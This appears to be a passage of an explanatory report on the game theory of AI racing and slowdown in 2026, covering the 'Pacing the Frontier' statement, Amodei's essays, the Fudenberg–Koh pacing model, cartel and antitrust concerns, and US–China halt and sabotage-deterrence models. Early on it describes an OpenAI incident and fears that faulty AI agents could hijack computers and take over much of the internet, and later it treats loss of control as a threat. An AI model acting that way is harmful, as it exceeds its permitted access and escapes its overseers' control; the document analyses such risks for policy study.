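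A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

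A statement like this changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could matter a lot in a stag hunt, where the main obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the others. Senior staff at rival companies signed the same text, which could reduce that doubt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

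His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

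Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, all spoke in favour. They endorsed a general direction, but a limit on progress also needs a number, a way to measure it and a consequence for exceeding it, and companies that agree on slowing down could still disagree about all of these. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

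President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fortune (2026) reported that his adviser David Sacks had complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences). On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei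 called the accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

The accord therefore covered much of Amodei's first step but left out the limits on progress in his second. A game theorist would expect this, because a company that lets in auditors loses little if its rivals break their word, while one that slows down might lose its place in the market.

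### Whether anyone has slowed down

On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The estimate came from METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic had given internal data.

On 30 November Amodei announced two restraints. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January for safety and security reasons. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait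 might grow over time.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the training delay at six weeks or more and noted that Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would run through six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

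A rough calculation supports him on the size of the effect. Suppose a company works at twice its earlier pace for a year, except for six weeks in which it makes no progress. It still makes as much progress as it would have made in about 21 months at the old pace. A delay in pre-training stops only part of the work, so the true effect is probably smaller. Anthropic has restrained itself in that it would otherwise have gone even faster, but it hasn't slowed down compared with last year.

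OpenAI had paused in July, before the essay appeared, after an accident of its own. In September Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might ease pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't slow research. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. OpenAI again joined the call for guardrails on 30 November.

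Small steps can still be sensible in a game of trust. A company that waits 14 days loses little if nobody follows, just as Jervis's well-fed hunter can wait at little risk to see what the others do. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, although one morning's price for a newly listed share is weak evidence. But a restraint that puts the company at little risk may also be too small to make anyone else safer.

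*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's example could spread. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. If this works, safety practices attract staff, and a company that is careful alone loses less than in the tables above. He conceded that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic thereby pulls its competitors into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety. That does more harm than good if, as he believes, even the best current safety practice falls far short of what is needed.

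### Could profit-seeking rivals hold back unaided?

The companies might slow down without generosity or a law. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published twelve days after Amodei's first essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace on their own. Unlike the teams in the 2013 race model, each firm can change its speed at any moment and respond to the other.

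A firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two years gains 2. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time while the frontier is above the threshold, but not otherwise. Its rate, called the hazard, either stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm was ahead. Pacing means advancing at speed g along the threshold.

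If A is a firm's own capability and B its rival's, its profit is

$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a firm that advances by 1 while its rival stands still raises its own profit by 65% and cuts the rival's by 26%. If both advance by 1, both profits rise by 22%. The ratio β/α, here 0.6, works much like the rivalry weight ψ, except that it applies to capability instead of payoffs and comes from customers switching, without any ill will between firms. If the ratio were 1, firms that advanced together would gain nothing.

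Suppose first that the two firms could decide as one, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. With future profits discounted at a rate r, each firm's prospects are worth the following multiples of its current yearly profit:

$$\text{Pacing} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{Racing} = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

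Pacing is at least as good for the pair when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

With g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, pacing is worth 5 and the cut-off is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same.

Two separate firms may not do what is best for the pair, so Fudenberg and Koh also look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold. They find two cut-offs. The lower is the same as the joint cut-off, 0.1 in the example. No pact can last below it, because either firm can race and get at least the value of racing, whatever the other does. The upper is (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in the example. Between the two, racing remains an equilibrium even though both firms would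 prefer to pace.

The cut-offs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down when its rival slows down too. A firm that slows down for a short time gives up capability at a rate of 1 − g. If its rival keeps racing, this reduces the growth of its profit by (1 − g)α. If the rival also slows down, that offsets part of the loss, and the reduction is only (1 − g)(α − β). In return, a firm in the lead avoids the hazard while it slows down. A leader therefore slows down alone only if the hazard is above 0.25, but both firms gain by slowing down together once it is above 0.1.

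| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

In the middle region the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up. The leader gains if both then pace. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety, and its prospects are worth 0.3396 times its initial yearly profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make a leader that expects no restraint from its rival race from the start.

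Public promises like those made in September could help here, because a firm that believes the other's promise has a reason to keep its own. Below the lower cut-off, promises would be useless. The firms could also support a pact by threatening to race forever once either of them stops pacing. In the example, this works at hazards of 0.1 and above, until the hazard is so high that the threat is no longer believable.

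### Why a more zero-sum market can make pacing easier

If β rises from 0.3 to 0.4, each firm's progress takes more from the other. The lower cut-off falls from 0.1 to 0.05, while the upper stays at 0.25. Firms that mostly take customers from each other gain little from advancing together, so less danger is enough to make them prefer pacing. When β equals α, any danger is enough. Raising ψ in the stag hunt table had the opposite effect because it also reduced the payoff from mutual care. Here, raising β reduces the payoff from mutual racing but leaves a paced pair's profits unchanged.

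Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms give up less by waiting when safety moves almost as fast as they do. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. At a hazard of 0.15, either outcome was possible before, but now only pacing is. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could instead increase the risk by persuading states to deploy sooner. Both effects seem possible. In their analysis, safety research makes a given system less dangerous, while here it raises the level of capability that is safe. However, Fudenberg and Koh found that if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

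Patience has no effect on the cut-offs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard rises with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace, because the worst dangers come late in a race and an impatient firm gives them little weight.

Real companies also have models that nobody outside has seen. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that cheats can then race in secret and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other reacts. In the middle region, with the hazard always below the upper cut-off, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.7 years at a hazard of 0.12, 1.8 years at 0.15 and 4.6 years at 0.2. Firms therefore need to see what their rivals are building sooner when the race is less dangerous. This makes Amodei's first step more important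 than such a modest measure might seem, since evaluators inside a company could report a secret advance before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as a possible evaluator.

The model gives less support to Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader either waits or first advances a little further, so the leader eventually gives up its lead. A leader that insisted on keeping its lead would need a different arrangement, which the follower would have less reason to accept.

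The other difficulty is timing. Once the frontier is above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up, and the firms lose growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.2 in the example, two tied firms would rather keep racing if catching up would take more than about 1.6 years. If the companies are already well past what they can control, as some of their critics believe, self-interest alone may no longer stop them. Amodei objected that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be useful. There may be only a limited period when a pause is late enough to be useful and early enough for the firms to want it.

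The model's numbers are all invented, and nobody knows the actual hazard. The model also has only two firms. With more firms, a pact between the leaders would reduce the danger only until an outsider passed them, and Chinese companies, or American ones that hadn't joined, would have a reason to try. Amodei left this problem to his third step, and by November he could welcome a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. On the other hand, the firms in the model ignore harm to the public, and executives who cared about it even a little would find pacing easier to sustain.

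### Would users pay for the pact?

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out users, who might lose from a joint slowdown. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by charging more or producing less. An agreement to improve products more slowly could work the same way. The companies would save on research and sell their existing models for longer, while customers went without better ones. Such an agreement could be positive-sum for its members but leave society as a whole worse off.

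American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but it generally lets each one slow down on its own. The legality of a slowdown may therefore depend largely on whether the public endorsements in September count as an agreement.

The economic distinction is less clear. Firms in the pacing equilibrium need no contract, because each expects the other to race if it doesn't hold back. Economists explain some cartels the same way, with a price war as the threat. Pacing is easiest to sustain when β is close to α, which is also when it looks most like a cartel. Firms then gain almost nothing from improving their products together, so they would stop to avoid even a tiny risk, though their users might lose a great deal.

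Suppose the example also counts benefits to users, and that when both firms advance, the combined benefits to firms and users grow at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.2 for profits alone. Pacing then raises the combined total only if the hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. At a hazard of 0.12, a pact is worth 5 to each firm, against 4.5 for racing, but the combined benefits, measured the same way, fall from 7.1 under racing to 6.25. The cartel objection is therefore right when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.14, because a pact benefits the firms but lowers the combined total.

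The reply is that a disaster would also harm users, and the calculation above counts only the loss of the product. If a disaster also did one-off damage worth more than about three years of the current combined benefits, pacing would be better overall even at a hazard of 0.12. A catastrophe bad enough to put both companies out of business would probably do much more damage than that. This reply seems right for severe dangers, but only if the hazard isn't tiny. At a hazard of 0.05, the damage would have to exceed 56 years of benefits for pacing to be better overall.

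At 0.05, though, the firms in the example wouldn't want a pact for their own safety. If real companies proposed one anyway, they would be either more public-spirited than the model assumes or profiting in a way it leaves out, such as through higher prices or lower research costs. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, because the companies know more about the danger than anyone else. It would help if independent evaluators published their own estimates of the risk and the pact didn't cover prices.

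Amodei's essay acknowledged that some of the coordination most important for pacing AI progress was legally difficult and would need government support. Companies can test their own models and give evaluators access without anyone's permission, but an antitrust lawyer would warn them against jointly limiting the speed of progress.

Government support could mean a formal exemption from antitrust law, or only guidance from regulators on what the law already allows. Guidance could assure companies that they may share incident reports and test methods, while leaving talks about prices or release dates open to legal challenge. An exemption broad enough to cover a limit on the pace of development would be harder to confine, and the companies would have an interest in keeping it after the danger had passed. But guidance can't legalize an agreement that the law forbids, so it might let companies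 share safety information without letting them agree to slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A leader has the most to gain from an agreement that fixes everyone's position. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests checking a leader's motives by seeing whether it would accept terms that let its rivals catch up.

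Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune. This is a fair answer to the charge that the rules would burden small competitors, but it doesn't answer the cartel objection, because a cartel makes money by holding back its own members.

By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and some form of pacing. A limit set by Congress would remove most of the antitrust problem, because competitors wouldn't have to agree on it among themselves. It would also bind companies that had never volunteered. The companies could still lobby for rules that suited them, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect government intervention to protect established firms.

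Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. A cartel seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for that. Mowshowitz agreed with him but thought that liability alone would not be enough, because companies' incentives would still be misaligned. One reason is that no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

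### Cooperation that speeds up the race

Antitrust law is generally more lenient towards joint research than towards agreements to hold back a product. In a race towards a dangerous technology, joint research may be the more dangerous of the two, because two labs that pool their computers, data and discoveries both become more valuable and are ready to deploy sooner.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, published in June 2026, describes a hidden drawback of cooperation between labs, which is that it leaves safety researchers less time. The paper uses the model with the "Suicide Region", in which developers deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. The value of a working system grows over time with random fluctuations, and a lab deploys once that value crosses a threshold. A deal between labs raises the value immediately without changing the threshold,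 so labs deploy sooner.

If the value grows by about 20% a year and a deal raises it by 10% for each lab, deployment comes roughly half a year earlier. (The paper's formula adds the two labs' gains together, which would double this.) If the chance that the system is safe after τ years of safety work is 1 − e^(−0.3τ), cutting that work from 5 years to 4.5 raises the chance of disaster from 22% to 26%. Both labs gain from the deal, but unless someone charges them for the extra risk, other people bear much of it.

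The proposed remedy is a matchmaker that would find suitable partners, help them reach an agreement and charge them a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which would raise the chance of safety and eventually close the Suicide Region. Labs would take part voluntarily because finding partners, negotiating terms and checking that each side kept them would be expensive without the matchmaker. A lab that secretly bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

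The fee is the weak point, because labs will pay it only if it is lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves. In the example above, the deal adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so the fee would be 3.6 if a disaster cost 100 and 36 if it cost 1,000. The worse the possible disaster, the more the matchmaker has to charge and the more the labs save by arranging the deal themselves. The threat of exclusion from later deals might stop them from bypassing the matchmaker, but only if they expect many such deals and the matchmaker finds out. If a high fee put the labs off cooperating at all, it would prevent the acceleration but raise no money for research.

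The scheme also needs alignment research that doesn't make models more capable, but much alignment research does. If too large a share of the funded work also advances capabilities, each new deal adds more danger than safety, and a matchmaker that arranges more deals makes the problem worse.

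## Would the United States and China gain from a halt to superintelligence?

Amodei left the problem of Chinese competitors to governments, and some campaigners want governments to go much further than pacing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans opposed developing it before then, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

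Critics mostly object that neither government would keep to a ban. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. It argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if America stopped. These critics see a halt as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends mainly on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and on how bad it is to come second.

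### How much danger ends the dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research institute RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each either develops AGI carefully or races, which is faster but neglects risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first, but if only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country races, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives. This harm covers misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

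A country that races against a careful rival raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

Abraham and colleagues treat c as a fixed amount. To see the effect of losing control, let c be q × L, where q is the probability that the winner loses control and L is the harm this does to each country. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and L is 20, so that a disaster costs each side twice what winning is worth. These numbers are invented, and they give the following payoffs:

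| Chance of losing control (q) | Both careful | One races alone (racer first) | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6, 6 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 6, 6 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | Boundary |
| 15% | 6, 6 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 6, 6 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | Stag hunt |

When q is 5%, racing is better whatever the other country does. When q is above 10%, the countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, though it would still race if it expected its rival to race. As q rises, a country needs less confidence in its rival to choose caution. It should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is at least 10% divided by q, which is 67% when q is 15% and 33% when q is 30%.

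Both governments have to believe in the danger. If Washington put q at 5% and Beijing put it at 20%, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing's best reply would be to race as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks alike, and conclude that cooperation depends on both judging the danger to be greater than the advantage of coming first.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this model however high q is, because one racing country is enough to expose both to the full risk. A country that is careful alone is no safer, even if it reaches AGI first. That seems too pessimistic. If the danger comes from the winner's own AI, a careful winner should be safer than a reckless one. Under the alternative assumption that only a winner that has raced can lose control, the same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma until q reaches about 13%, and a stag hunt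 from there to 40%. Above 40%, each country would rather be careful even if the other races, since its own recklessness would only make a disaster more likely.

### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the race in this second way and allows one of the two states to start with a lead. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. A state that pauses avoids this risk but gives up 0.15 of its capability score. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a disaster. Unlike in the 2013 race model, C can be set to match how bad a government thinks human extinction would be.

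Roussel and colleagues also include a number σ, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula one state always wins, though, so σ really measures how much luck decides the winner. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
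| Loser keeps 30%, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between each pair of thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In the first row, a mutual pause can last only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad. Neither figure is very high for a government that takes extinction seriously.

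When one country is ahead, the follower needs more persuading to pause. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice (with W at 1 and σ at 0.1). By racing alone, the follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause, and the pause is more secure than it would be between equals because the leader has no reason to break it. So if the United States is ahead, its caution alone won't stop the race, and China will need most of the persuading.

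The 15% risk is estimated from surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Governments' beliefs about the risk matter more. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' concern has grown, citing open letters and polls from 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. These show that experts and the public are worried, but they are weaker evidence that the people who would have to sign an agreement are worried too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

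Neither model describes a true halt, because in both of them careful countries still build the technology and one of them still wins. A follower that pauses in the example above accepts an 88% chance of losing. Under a real ban, nobody would win and the follower would keep its present position, so the models probably understate how attractive a ban would be to China. They probably also understate the temptation to cheat, because a country that broke a real ban would almost certainly come first if its rival had stopped altogether.

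### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do consider a true halt, though with less mathematics. They argue against a proposed American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. The proposal rests on the beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and will act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

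They expect the first danger to be war. A country that is about to lose its independence has reason to attack while it still can, and only three things would make an attack unlikely. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which would be hard at such a scale. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Chinese spies might also copy the work, in which case the American lead wouldn't last, and if they couldn't, China's remaining option would be to attack.

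The second danger is loss of control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves so suddenly that rivals can neither catch up nor intervene, and sudden improvement leaves the least time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat every army would also do the most damage if people lost control of it. The third danger is domestic. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States, which the race was meant to protect.

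Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will.

That figure is low because it assumes that being left behind is only 1 point worse than racing together. If being left behind were worth −20, the required chance would be 72%. Katzke and Futerman write that states need less trust when the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is wider. This is true if nothing else changes, but a decisive advantage also makes it much worse to be cheated. They could answer that a race would be nearly as bad as surrender because it would so often end in war or loss of control. The disagreement would then be about how dangerous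 the race is, and calling it a trust dilemma doesn't settle that.

### Sabotage and the threat of it

A country that fears losing can also try to slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. The game becomes more unstable when Root adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, or the option of a first strike. In the last version, both countries also face growing risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, which could create the conditions for cooperation.

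*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents mutual sabotage as a way to keep the peace. It describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

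A threat of this kind works by lowering the payoff from racing alone. In the table above, a lone racer gets 7 when the chance of losing control is 5%, compared with 6 if both countries are careful. If the racer expects its rival to wreck enough of the project to bring that 7 below 6, racing alone becomes worse than both countries being careful. The threat then turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without the need for a treaty, and it doesn't have to be carried out as long as both countries believe it.

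A government needs to know how far its rival has progressed to use the threat well. During the Cold War, governments could count missiles and bombers by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government may attack a harmless project if it acts too early and will prevent nothing if it acts too late, and fast progress shortens the time between those two mistakes.

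The other difficulty is escalation, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war to stop apparently harmless research, so a rival might not take the threat seriously. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The danger is that the rival may ignore the threat for years and then find that it was real. Katzke and Futerman warn that an attacker could also convince itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

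Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make itself harder to harm on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. Resilience raises the payoff in the table for the country that is left behind, which makes holding back less risky.

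### What inspection does to the payoffs

An agreement with inspectors could make cheating less attractive without any threat of attack. Katzke and Futerman write that verification doesn't change the payoffs of the game, and this is correct for the four outcomes in the table. But inspection lowers the payoff a government can expect from planning to cheat, because if it is caught in time, it ends up in a mutual race instead of racing alone.

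Suppose a country starts racing in secret, and let h be the chance that AGI arrives before the other side notices. If the other side notices before then, it races too. With q at 5%, the cheating country can expect 7 if it goes unnoticed and 5 if it is caught, or 5 + 2h on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so the country keeps it if h is below 50%. Inspectors who would catch cheating in time more than half the time are therefore enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the general condition is that h must be below 10 × q. If q is only 2%, the inspectors have to succeed at least 80% of the time. If q is above 10%, the country has no incentive to cheat even without inspectors.

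Inspectors would still help build trust, because a country that discovers cheating can start racing before it has lost. With q at 15%, a country without inspectors should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to be careful too. If inspectors had a 70% chance of catching a cheat in time, that threshold would fall to 20%. A halt therefore doesn't require the two governments to like each other or inspections to be perfect.

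Abraham and colleagues also reach this condition using a longer version of their game, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. A round is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. If both countries earn the same from AI before AGI whatever they choose, the threat deters cheating when the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 10 × q. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more during that time than mutual racing does. It gets harder as AGI comes closer, because a country that cheats is more likely to finish before the other can respond, so a pact that would have held several years before AGI might fail in the final months.

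An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem explains why arms control is rare. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike, so AI in general is a very poor candidate for control. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be a much better one, because it would need enormous data centres that outsiders can see, and no country's economy would depend on it yet.

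This may be too optimistic. The first superintelligence could grow out of ordinary commercial models and share their data centres, so inspectors would struggle to tell it apart from a company's next product. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and each improvement raises h. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run these improvements will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A halt that inspectors could enforce today might be unenforceable in ten years, and by then it would have to bind many countries besides the United States and China.

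### Does the first to arrive win everything?

All these results depend on how much better it is to come first than second. In the RAND table, where coming first was worth 10 and coming second 2, the prisoner's dilemma ended when q reached 10%. The dilemma would end at 2.5% if coming second were worth 8, and at 25% if coming second were worth −10. So a government that expects the loser to share most of the benefits should accept much less danger than one that expects the loser to be conquered.

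Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a peaceful route to a decisive advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, growth might speed up, because AI could do the research and build the machines that produce more AI. The country that started first would then pull further ahead every year.

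Suppose two countries' economies follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. If both grow at a steady 30% a year, the leader is always 1.3 times as large as the follower. If growth instead rises from 30% to 60%, 120% and 240% in successive years, the leader becomes 1.6, then 2.2, then 3.4 times as large, although it is still only a year ahead. To produce 99% of their combined output, the leader would have to grow 99-fold in a single year. If growth hit a physical limit before that happened, the follower would catch up.

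Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. The analysis doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop it. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the lead would be hard to steal, because once AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human researchers could leak it or be bribed. By that argument, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. These conditions are demanding. A country that expected to fall to 1% of the world economy would have strong reason to attack the leader or cut off its trade, as *The Manhattan Trap* predicts.

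Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that coming first matters so much. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises his studies of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, which found that leadership depended less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he says the countries that led past industrial revolutions weren't necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. He attributes much of the difference to education and training, which determine how many people can use a new technology. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and would do better to concentrate on "running fast" than on restricting China's access.

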